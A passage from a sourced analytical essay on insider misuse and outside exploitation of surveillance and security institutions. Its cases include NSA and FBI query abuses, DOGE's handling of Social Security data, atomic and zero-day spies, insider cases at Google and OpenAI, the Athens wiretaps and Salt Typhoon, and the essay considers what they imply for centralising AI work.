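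Auditors worked quickly when they found something, but they found only a third of the known cases. They missed a man who spent about five years listening to the calls of women he had no official reason to monitor. They also missed people whose cases might never have been counted if they had not confessed. The real total is therefore higher than 12, though nobody knows by how much. Even ten times as many cases in a decade would be few for an agency with tens of thousands of staff.

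The penalties were light. Seven of the 12 people retired or resigned before the agency disciplined them, and the inspector general mentions no prosecution. The software protected only some people from these searches. When one employee searched for his own home number and his foreign girlfriend's, it blocked the first search because the number belonged to an American, but allowed the second.

Errors are far more common than deliberate misuse. An internal NSA audit that *The Washington Post* published in August 2013 listed 2,776 breaches of the rules in one year, most of them unintended. An agency that reports only deliberate misuse will seem to have almost no problem, but if it reports only the total number of breaches, many of its staff may seem to be spying on their fellow citizens.

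The FBI's figures are especially easy to misread. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act requires American firms to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, including messages from Americans who write to them. FBI staff may search this material for information about an American only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. Justice Department lawyers check samples of the searches and report breaches to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret.

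In an April 2022 opinion, which the government released a year later, the court reported more than 278,000 improper searches and described the breaches as "persistent and widespread". FBI staff had searched for people arrested during the protests over the killing of George Floyd in 2020. One analyst searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate in one batch, believing that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had a close enough connection to foreign activity.

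That batch accounts for thousands of improper searches, but it resulted from one decision by one person, who had apparently misunderstood the rule. Until 2021 the FBI's software also included Section 702 material in searches unless the user remembered to exclude it. So the gap between the FBI's 278,000 and the NSA's 12 mostly reflects what each body was counting. The FBI's breaches can still do harm, because a protester loses privacy when an agent reads their messages, even if the agent misread the rules.

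The FBI then made staff opt in to such searches, write down a reason and get a lawyer's approval for large batches. According to the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI made 119,383 searches for Americans in the year to November 2022, 57,094 the next year and 5,518 the year after. These totals include proper searches as well as improper ones, so the fall only suggests that staff break the rules less. The totals also depend on what the FBI counts as a search. In 2024 Justice Department lawyers learned that staff had been using a filter to pick out particular people's communications without recording this as a search. Staff could also fool a reviewer who samples the records with a plausible lie.

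Local police in the United States have access to networks of automatic licence-plate readers, which photograph passing cars. Companies such as Flock Safety let an officer in one town search cameras across the country. No national body counts misuse, so the known cases come from arrests, local reporters and search logs that campaigners obtain. In November 2025 state investigators in Georgia arrested the police chief of Braselton, accusing him of using the cameras to stalk and harass people. In early 2026 prosecutors charged a Milwaukee officer with looking up the licence plates of a romantic partner and the partner's former boyfriend more than a hundred times. These are accusations rather than convictions, but both closely resemble the NSA cases.

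The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reviewed some 12 million searches that police made on Flock's network between December 2024 and October 2025. It found that more than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests. Some of those officers may have been investigating real crimes, but it is rarely possible to tell from the log, which contains only the reason the officer typed in. A police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, searched for a former girlfriend and her new boyfriend 228 times in 2023 and entered invented reasons, so anyone counting suspicious-looking entries would have missed his searches.

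### The Social Security data

Logs are less useful once data leaves the systems they cover. The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, has been unable to work out what happened to some of its data in March 2025.

In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to modernise federal technology, and ordered agencies to give it prompt access to their unclassified records. Trade unions and others sued over the access of a DOGE team that worked inside the SSA. On 20 March 2025 a federal judge, Ellen Hollander, issued a temporary order restricting that access. Ten months later the government had to correct what it had told her. In its notice, which the plaintiffs' lawyer Swift (2026) forwarded to the appeals court, it admitted several things:

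- On 3 March a team member emailed an encrypted file to the Department of Homeland Security and copied in a senior DOGE adviser outside the SSA. The SSA believes that the file held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. Its staff cannot open the file, and do not know whether the adviser had the password.
- Between 7 and 17 March, team members shared data through Cloudflare, an outside company whose servers the SSA had not approved for this purpose. The SSA cannot tell what they shared or whether it is still there.
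- On the morning of 24 March, after the judge's order, a team member searched personal information in the Numident, the SSA's master file of Social Security numbers. The SSA cut off the team's access around noon.
- Also on 24 March, a team member sent a signed "Voter Data Agreement" to a political group that hoped to find voter fraud and overturn election results in some states. Nobody had reviewed the agreement under the SSA's procedures for sharing data.

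The SSA referred the voter-data matter to the office that enforces the Hatch Act, which limits federal employees' political activity. The SSA's commissioner, Bisignano (2026), told the Senate that a search of emails and computers had found no evidence that the group received any data. He also disclosed that the person who signed the agreement had been the acting chief information officer. If the SSA is right that nobody outside the DOGE team knew, this was an individual's misuse of office, but that individual shared responsibility for keeping the data safe. It is not known whether the team members who used Cloudflare meant to get round the rules or were merely in a hurry.

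Whistleblowers allege much more. The SSA's chief data officer complained in 2025 that DOGE staff had copied the Numident to a cloud server without the required security monitoring. American Oversight, which is suing for the records, writes in *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?* that the January notice "seemingly confirmed" this complaint. That goes too far, because the government admitted only to the Cloudflare links, whose contents it does not know. A second whistleblower alleged that a former DOGE engineer had boasted of taking the Numident and a file of more than 500 million living and dead people to a new job on a thumb drive. The government replied that *The Washington Post*, which reported the claim, had not confirmed it. Bracken (2026), in *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE's SSA moves after 'inadequate responses'*, describes a third complaint, about a plan to add 2.7 million people to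 the SSA's list of the dead to trigger immigration enforcement. Such a plan, if it existed, would be closer to abuse by leaders than to misuse by staff.

The courts have not decided whether any of these allegations is true. The lawsuit was about whether the SSA could lawfully give the team access. The Supreme Court suspended Hollander's longer-term ban in June 2025, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit (2026) threw it out in April 2026 by nine votes to six, because the plaintiffs had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm. Even so, the majority called the government's admissions "alarming", and Hollander quoted that remark in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Order* (2026), which let the plaintiffs demand evidence. Government lawyers objected in the Social Security Administration's *Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order*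 (2026) that there was nothing to remedy because the DOGE team had left, and that the plaintiffs had never pleaded misuse. Hollander (2026), in *Order*, rejected the objection on 26 June.

The SSA learned of the voter agreement in November 2025, about eight months after an official signed it, and only through a review unrelated to the lawsuit. The NSA's auditors found their colleague's search for a former girlfriend in four days. One difference is that the NSA employee had stayed within a system that recorded the search. *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, examined DOGE's access to data at several agencies, and its title indicates that the SSA is not the only body with such gaps.

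### Why organisations overlook warning signs

Colleagues often notice that something is wrong long before auditors do. According to a study that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97 per cent of people who had sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure had already worried a supervisor or co-worker, but their employers had not acted.

Bunn and Sagan trace part of the problem to pride. Casinos and diamond mines assume that some employees will steal, but intelligence agencies and nuclear organisations see their staff as a carefully screened elite and come to believe that traitors work somewhere else. After Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, ordered an assault on Sikh separatists in 1984, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. Gandhi refused because removing them would have undermined her claim to be secular. Two of the bodyguards, including a personal favourite,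 killed her that October.

Whether staff act on warning signs about a colleague depends as much on their incentives as on their attitudes. In 2009 Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. He had defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues for years, and an FBI-led task force had intercepted his emails to a suspected terrorist. Removing an officer took a lot of work, and the army was short of psychiatrists. Some colleagues feared that disciplining a Muslim officer for his opinions would look like discrimination. They also knew that Hasan would soon move to another base, where others would have to deal with him.

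Poor record-keeping made matters worse. The army kept detailed notes on an officer at each base and destroyed them when the officer moved on. The evaluations it sent on with Hasan were all favourable. Task-force officers in San Diego wanted an investigation, but Washington was responsible for the case, and each office believed that the other was monitoring his emails. An official in Washington then read the evaluations and decided that the emails were research. This could happen without anyone being a fool or a sympathiser, because most of those involved saw little of the evidence and made the choice that caused them least trouble.

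Managers also let warnings pass for a statistical reason that the 97 per cent figure does not show. Suppose that ten people in an organisation of 10,000 will one day commit sabotage, and that 5 per cent of the harmless staff also behave in ways that worry their colleagues. About ten future saboteurs will attract attention, along with some 500 people who will never do anything, so a worrying employee has only about a 2 per cent chance of being a saboteur. A manager who dismisses a report will nearly always turn out to have been right, and so will learn to dismiss later ones.

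False alarms from machines have the same effect. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 site in Tennessee, where the United States stores enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of bombs. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had grown tired of checking. Guards inside the building heard the protesters hammering on the wall before dawn and took it for construction work.

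Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how many organisations ignored similar signs and came to no harm. Their advice is modest enough to hold despite this limitation. They advise managers to reward people who report problems, drop pointless rules that teach staff to ignore the useful ones, and guard against theft even when they trust every employee. They also warn against relying on any single barrier. In one study they cite, testers defeated all 120 types of tamper-evident seal tested, in about five minutes on average, using materials from a hardware shop.

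## Outsiders who recruit or coerce staff

An employee who steals for an outsider has to deal with that person, sometimes for years, whereas a clerk who looks up a former partner can act alone. An outsider who wants material from a central authority must first find out which staff can reach it, then look for a motive that might persuade one of them to hand it over, make contact, and receive the material. Each step is risky. Someone may notice a stranger asking who works where, and an employee may report an unwelcome offer.

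Employees may help outsiders for money, out of belief in their cause, to protect relatives, or out of fear. In the mid-1950s, KGB officers photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, having sex with men, which was a crime in both countries. They threatened to expose him, and he passed them naval secrets until his arrest in 1962. The threat worked because Vassall could not tell his superiors without risking his job and his liberty. An authority can weaken blackmail by making it safe for staff to admit to debts, affairs or illness. It can do much less to protect an employee whose parents live under the government that wants the secret.

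Sometimes the insider approaches the outsider. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists who gave American atomic bomb designs to the Soviet Union, both volunteered. So did A. Q. Khan, who took European uranium-enrichment designs to Pakistan, and Peter Williams, a defence-contractor executive who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker. All four already had a motive and some access, so the outsider only had to accept. A handful of famous cases cannot show how common volunteers are, but an authority will miss them if it only trains its staff to report suspicious strangers.

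| | Fuchs | Hall | Khan | Williams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Communist belief | Fear of an American nuclear monopoly | Patriotism, after India's nuclear test | Money |
| Access | Senior theoretical work on the bomb | Junior physicist at Los Alamos | Metallurgist and translator at a subcontractor | Executive with full access to a secure network |
| Duration | 1941–49 | From October 1944 | About a year, to December 1975 | April 2022 to summer 2025 |
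| Detection | Decoded Soviet telegrams | Decoded Soviet telegrams | A colleague's suspicions | Stolen code on sale abroad |
| Damage | An earlier Soviet bomb | Confirmation of what Fuchs supplied | Centrifuges for Pakistan, and later for other states | Eight components sold, some of them resold |

### Fuchs and Hall at Los Alamos

Fuchs was a German Communist who fled to Britain in 1933. He joined British research on an atomic bomb in 1941 and soon offered information to Soviet intelligence through a fellow exile. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs. In June 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

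Hall, an American, was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos. In October 1944, while he was on leave in New York, he and a college friend looked for a Soviet official who would listen. He later said he had worried about what might happen if the United States alone had the bomb. He and Fuchs did not know about each other, so Soviet officials could check each man's reports against the other's.

American codebreakers identified Fuchs and Hall from wartime Soviet telegrams. Fuchs confessed in January 1950 and served nine years of a 14-year sentence. Hall admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951. Prosecutors never charged him. They had little evidence apart from the telegrams, which officials did not want to reveal in court. The public learned what he had done only in the mid-1990s.

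In 1934 the German consul in Bristol told the local police that Fuchs was a Communist. MI5, the British security service, gave this little weight because it came from the Nazi government, and later inquiries did not stop him from getting secret work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, then relied on a British assurance that the security services had cleared Fuchs, and the Americans did not check him themselves.

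Groves wanted each scientist to know only what his own task required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, thought this would slow the work too much and won permission for scientists at Los Alamos to discuss the whole bomb with one another. One site therefore held nearly the complete design, and a 19-year-old could learn much of it.

At the earlier made-up leak rate of one person in a thousand each year, a staff of a thousand has a 63 per cent chance of at least one leak in a year. If everyone knows the whole secret, that is also the chance of losing all of it. If instead four groups of 250 people each know a different quarter, the chance of some leak is still 63 per cent, but an outsider who wants the whole design needs a leaker in every group, which has a chance of (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰)⁴, or about one in 400. The calculation assumes that people leak independently and that scientists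 who cannot talk to one another can still build the bomb, which Oppenheimer doubted.

Centralisation clearly made the loss larger, but it is less clear that it made a loss more likely. Fuchs had begun spying in Britain before Los Alamos existed. The site's isolation also hindered his spying, and Soviet intelligence lost touch with him for about half a year after he moved there. Hall, however, spied because of the American monopoly, a motive he would not have had if several countries had been building the bomb together.

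### Khan and the centrifuge designs

The design that Khan took belonged to a much more dispersed organisation. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had agreed in 1970 to develop gas centrifuges through a consortium called Urenco. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at great speed to concentrate the form of uranium needed for reactors and, at much higher purity, for bombs. In 1972 Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm that was one of the consortium's subcontractors.

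India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. That September Khan wrote to Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister, to offer his skills. At about the same time he spent just over two weeks at the consortium's plant in Almelo, translating German centrifuge designs into Dutch. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious after seeing centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and told his managers. The firm moved Khan to less sensitive work in October 1975. In December he left for Pakistan with copies of the designs and knowledge of the companies that could supply the parts.

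The Dutch authorities had suspected Khan before he left but did not arrest him. Ruud Lubbers, the economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked them to let Khan go so that it could watch him. Veerman lost his job. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict two years later because he had never properly received the summons.

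Spreading the work across countries and companies made this loss more likely. A German company working alone would not have needed a translator in the Netherlands, and Khan worked for a subcontractor with lax security. The consortium also had a weakness of centralised control. It had pooled its members' designs, so one employee of a Dutch firm could take German technology as well.

Even with the designs, Pakistan had to buy specialised parts from abroad, often from the suppliers Khan had got to know, and it did not test nuclear weapons until 1998. By then Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment laboratory with great independence, was working with a network of businessmen to supply centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2004 he confessed on television, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him. Pakistan's government says it did not authorise the sales, but many outside experts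 doubt this. Either way, the three European governments could not supervise Khan's laboratory, although it held a copy of their designs.

### Williams and the hacking tools

Williams's motive for selling was money. He had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's equivalent of the NSA, before joining the company that became Trenchant. Trenchant, part of the American defence firm L3Harris, makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Many such tools exploit "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.

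According to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, Williams opened an email account in April 2022 under the name John Taylor and wrote to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. His first contract was worth about $240,000, and one he signed in December 2023 was worth $2 million. The broker promised further payments if he kept the tools working after software makers changed their products, so it was paying for his future access as well as for code he had already taken. It is not clear whether the broker knew who he was. An outsider that advertises high prices can wait for insiders to make contact, without first finding out who has access.

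Williams told the court that he had suffered from depression, burnout and financial pressure, though he accepted that these did not cause his crimes. Prosecutors answered that he had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the same years and simply wanted a more luxurious life. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that he spent over $718,000 on holidays. He earned more than $775,000 in 2024 alone, so a check for low pay would not have flagged him.

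In October 2024, the month Williams became Trenchant's general manager, the company learned that a foreign broker had some of its code. It opened an internal inquiry and gave Williams oversight of the person conducting it. His access to the secure network let him view all activity and logs, as well as the tools. Williams later led a video call in which the company suspended a developer, whom it then dismissed. The developer said he had worked only on iPhone tools and had no access to the browser tools that colleagues told him he was suspected of stealing. Prosecutors say Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame for Williams's conduct.

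In June 2025 Williams signed a $500,000 contract to sell another tool, which he delivered days before he met FBI agents to discuss the thefts. He told them how an insider might have stolen the tools, and later admitted that he had been describing his own method. When the agents confronted him with their evidence in August, he confessed.

The former general manager for a US defense contractor pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets (Department of Justice, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*). On 24 February 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison (Department of Justice, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*) and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, cryptocurrency and luxury goods. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and its owner the same day.

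The damage is hard to measure. Williams accepted that he had cost his employer $35 million, but that figure covers the company's lost business, not the harm to people whose devices may have been hacked. Prosecutors said the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices. Williams's lawyer replied that they were unclassified commercial products, that Williams had picked those he thought least harmful, and that nobody had shown he knew they would reach the Russian government. However, the Treasury says Operation Zero resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user, and Williams kept selling after he discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold.

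Centralisation probably made this loss more likely, and almost certainly made it larger. L3Harris formed Trenchant in 2018 by merging two specialist firms, so someone at the top of the new company could access what both developed. Several allied governments bought from it, and one theft harmed the intelligence services of at least two of them. If those governments had bought from many small firms, each thief could have taken less, but there would have been more executives for a broker to tempt. Letting one person use the tools, see the logs and oversee the inquiry was the more avoidable mistake.

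### Using personnel records to choose targets

Outsiders who cannot wait for a volunteer can use personnel records to learn who has access and who might be open to persuasion. By 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees, carried out most of the government's background checks, including those the Defense Department had once done itself. That year the OPM disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. Applicants for secret work list their foreign relatives, debts, drug use and some mental health treatment so that investigators can spot anyone a foreign intelligence service might bribe or blackmail. The same answers could help a foreign service find those people. American officials suspected China, which denied responsibility.

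Suppose that an agency has 10,000 employees, of whom 100 can reach a particular secret, and that 5 per cent of staff in every job have serious debts. Five people then have both the access and the debts. An outsider who approached staff at random would have to try 2,000 people, on average, for each of these five. If one person in ten reports an approach, the chance of making even 50 approaches without a report is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of 1 per cent. An outsider with the personnel files could approach only the five, with a 59 per cent chance that none of them would report it. The files let the outsider avoid most of the people who would raise the alarm, though they do not make anyone more willing to betray an employer.

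Stolen records can also expose people who are not in them. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) kept its own personnel files, so the hackers did not get them from the OPM. But some CIA officers work abroad posing as diplomats, and the OPM held files on real diplomats. A foreign intelligence service could compare an embassy's staff list with the stolen files and look for names that were missing. *The Washington Post* reported in 2015 that the CIA had withdrawn several officers from Beijing as a precaution.

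In September 2026 hackers broke into the FBI's jobs website and exposed personal details of thousands of its employees. Winter and Satter (2026) report in *Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say* that the material included detailed descriptions of named employees' counterintelligence work, the home addresses of people who handle human sources, and medical and psychiatric records. A foreign intelligence service would learn from such files which officers are trying to catch its spies, where some of them live and what they might want to hide.

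The FBI blamed a contractor for failing to install a security patch and removed that person from its work. Winter and Satter's sources identified the contractor's employer as the consulting firm Accenture and the software as Oracle's PeopleSoft, for which Oracle had issued fixes in June. The missed patch may explain how the hackers got in, but not why they could reach psychiatric records through a system connected to a jobs website.

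ShinyHunters, a group that steals data to extort money, said it was responsible. Such a group may have no interest in recruiting anyone, but a foreign intelligence service could buy or steal the data from it. Police in Jordan have detained a key suspect, who is reportedly cooperating, so the FBI may learn who else has copies. It is not publicly known how often stolen personnel files lead to recruitment, since neither side has much reason to disclose it.

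### Ding and Google

AI companies attract the same kinds of approach, and their staff can also take secrets abroad to build their own businesses. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, began copying confidential files in May 2022. He copied more than a thousand files about the chips, networks and software in the data centres where Google trains its AI models. Within weeks of copying the first files, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer at a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own company in China. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building, which made it look as if he was at work. Google became suspicious in late 2023 after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company.

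Prosecutors first charged Ding with theft of trade secrets and later added economic espionage charges (Hoodline, *San Francisco Jury Set To Grill Ex-Google Engineer*, 2025). The espionage charges require proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of each crime.

Ding's aim is less certain. *Former Google engineer accused of stealing trade secrets could be con artist* (Miller, 2026) quotes the judge as saying during the trial that it seemed "quite plausible" that Ding had never believed he could copy Google's technology. On that view, he wanted to impress investors, largely for his own benefit. The verdict means the jury nevertheless found that he intended to help the Chinese government, or at least knew that he would. In either case, Google lost control of the files. A rival would still need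 a great many chips and a lot of money to build the system they described, so the theft was closer to Khan's than to the theft of a model's weights.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint against him. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to attend meetings there.

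Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*. OpenAI says it has found no evidence of Alfozan taking customer data or source code.

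Prosecutors allege that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) also reports their allegation that a Saudi military official paid for Alfozan's wife and son to leave the country the day after Alfozan's arrest. At that point, prosecutors had not said what he might have wanted to do with any recordings.

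Alfozan's lawyers answered that he had bought one-way tickets for the family more than two weeks before the date prosecutors give for the recorder's installation. They said the couple planned to spend his parental leave in Saudi Arabia after the birth of their son. They also said he had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview the following month.

Judge Alex Tse at first kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his bond, whatever the amount, an offer Tse compared to a blank cheque. On 24 November Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and an order not to leave Northern California. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." The defence had told the court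 that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

The next day prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail, and a hearing was due on 3 December, KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported. Prosecutors now allege that investigators found dozens of meeting recordings, with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and subject. They also describe contacts with a Saudi ministry, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). His lawyer says he has complied with his release terms and is not a flight risk.

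If the new allegations are true, someone systematically collected OpenAI's conversations, but it would still be unclear for whom. The present charge does not require prosecutors to prove that anyone in Saudi Arabia asked for or received a recording. An outsider's failed attempt to hire an engineer is also quite different from recruiting a spy. The case cannot count as an example of external exploitation until there is evidence that the recordings were meant for someone else.

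*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers want AI companies to control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly. Tighter control would have made it harder for Ding to collect so many files. It is less clear that it would help against a hidden recorder, since Alfozan already had no right to be in the meetings.

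Putting the most advanced AI work into a single project would give outsiders fewer organisations to target, but each person they recruited might be able to give them more, as at Los Alamos. The project could let many employees use a model while allowing only a few to copy its weights. Research ideas would be harder to protect this way, because a scientist who understands an idea well enough to work on it can also explain it to someone else.

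## Outsiders who break into the authority's data and tools

An outsider who can get into an authority's computers from another country may not need to recruit anyone. The intruder also benefits from work the authority has already done, such as choosing which phones to watch or finding a flaw in widely used software. Whoever controls the equipment that copies suspects' calls can use it just as easily to copy a minister's.

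### Lawful intercept

Many phone networks contain lawful intercept equipment, which lets authorised agencies tap customers' communications. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) makes it compulsory in the United States. Congress passed the law because digital exchanges and mobile phones were making it harder for police to tap a line by attaching a wire to it. Phone companies must be able to isolate one customer's communications and pass them to an agency that has a court order or other lawful authority. The law covers both the content of calls and call-identifying information, such as the numbers a customer dials, according to the privacy group EPIC (2025). Regulators extended the law to broadband and internet telephony in 2005.

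As a safeguard, CALEA requires one of the company's employees to switch on any tap inside its exchange, so the police cannot start one by themselves. This may stop a detective who has no warrant, but an intruder who controls the equipment can switch on the tap without the employee.

The system needs a list of the numbers under surveillance, and a foreign spy service may want the list more than the recordings. Some of the orders that phone companies carry out come under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and concern suspected agents of foreign powers. Suppose a foreign service has 40 agents in the United States and the FBI is tapping four of them. If the service only suspects that something is wrong, it has to withdraw people more or less at random. With the list, it can warn those four, or use them to feed the FBI false information, and let the other 36 carry on with more confidence.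 (It could still be mistaken about some of the 36, since the FBI can watch people in other ways.)

Spies were interested in such lists well before the recent cases. American officials told *The Washington Post* in 2013 that Chinese hackers who broke into Google a few years earlier had accessed a database of court orders, which included information about accounts under surveillance.

### The Athens phone taps

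*The Athens Affair* (2007), by Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, reconstructs the best-documented case of intruders using intercept functions for themselves. In 2003 Vodafone Greece installed a software upgrade from its supplier, Ericsson, that included functions for tapping calls. Vodafone had not bought the software for managing those functions, which Ericsson sold separately, so the functions sat unused in the exchanges.

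In August 2004, around the time of the Athens Olympics, intruders secretly installed software that switched on the wiretapping functions built into Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges. The exchanges then sent copies of certain customers' calls to prepaid mobile phones. The intruders tapped more than 100 phones, including those of the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice.

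In a complete installation, the management software keeps a record of authorised taps, which an auditor can compare with the taps the exchange is actually running. Vodafone had no such record. It learned of the intrusion only because the intruders made a mistake while updating their own software in January 2005, which stopped some customers' text messages from arriving. Ericsson's engineers investigated the fault and found the hidden software by early March. Vodafone removed it within days, which alerted the intruders before the police could trace the prepaid phones.

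Nobody has established who the intruders were or whether a Vodafone employee helped them. Costas Tsalikidis, the company's head of network planning, was found dead the day after the removal. The Greek authorities treated his death as suicide, but the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2017 that they had not investigated it properly. In 2015 Greece issued an arrest warrant for a former CIA officer over the tapping, but there has been no trial.

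Bostrom's suggestion of building a surveillance system early and leaving most of it switched off looks less safe after the Athens wiretapping case. An agency that uses its wiretaps every week has some chance of noticing one it did not order. Nobody at Vodafone had any reason to check wiretapping functions that the company thought were not in use.

### Salt Typhoon

In October 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a Chinese hacking group, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into American phone and internet companies and might have reached their wiretap systems. In *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier inferred from the wording of that first report that the hackers had gone through intermediary firms that handle wiretap requests.

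A senior FBI official gave reporters a different account in December. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say*, the intercept systems were only one of several targets, and the hackers did not always enter through them. At two of the companies, the hackers explored other parts of the network before they moved to the CALEA equipment. By December they had broken into about 80 providers in the United States and abroad and accessed the communications of about 150 selected people, including associates of Donald Trump, then president-elect.

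The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had said in November that the hackers took customers' call records, the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. Only the last of these necessarily relates to wiretap orders. Anyone who controls enough of a phone network can take its call records, whether or not the network has intercept equipment.

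The damage is hard to measure, partly because many of the companies' devices kept no adequate logs. In December 2024 officials could not say that the hackers had gone, and in August 2025 the FBI put the number of American organisations affected at about 200. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone companies, ruled that CALEA itself obliges them to secure their networks against intruders. Industry groups objected, and under new leadership the commission withdrew the ruling that November. It no longer interprets CALEA as imposing a general duty to secure networks, although the law still requires phone companies to provide wiretap access.

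### The FBI's surveillance records

Each phone company holds only the orders that concern its own customers, while the FBI collects the results from all of them. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal activity on an unclassified system that stores data from pen registers and trap-and-trace devices, which record whom a person calls and who calls them but not what they say. The breach, suspected to be Chinese, exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers*. The system also held personal information about people under investigation, according to TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’*.

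Even without names, a foreign service can compare the phone numbers with those of its own agents and work out who knows whom. John Fokker, a former Dutch police official, told Nextgov/FCW that a service could learn from such data whom to cut ties with or bring home.

The FBI said the intruders had gained access through a third party. In its first notice to Congress, quoted in Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026), the government described their techniques as sophisticated and said they had used the infrastructure of "a commercial Internet Service Provider vendor". The security of the FBI's records therefore depended partly on a company that the FBI did not run.

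The Justice Department classed the breach as a "major incident". IBTimes UK's *Chinese Cyberattack on FBI Systems Reveals Sensitive Surveillance Processes in Ongoing Investigations* explains this legal category as a breach likely to cause demonstrable harm to, for example, national security, foreign relations or civil liberties. An agency that makes this finding must tell Congress within seven days. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, said the bureau rarely applies the label to its own systems.

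The hackers' identity is less certain. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that investigators suspected hackers linked to China, but Nextgov/FCW could not confirm this, and the notice to Congress did not name a suspect. The suspicion is plausible after the Salt Typhoon hacks, but any intelligence service the FBI watches would have wanted the same data.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance* that the September theft of FBI employees' data exposed some who work on electronic surveillance. In November, the Associated Press reported in *FBI Investigating Apparent Hack of Its Key National Criminal Justice Database* (2026) that the FBI was investigating an apparent hack of the National Crime Information Center, the database where police across the country look up wanted people and stolen cars. By December, officials thought that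 hackers tied to China had probably broken into the database and into systems used by the CIA, using an AI hacking tool called Artex. Constantin (2026) notes in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that the significance of these breaches was still unclear.

### Keys under doormats

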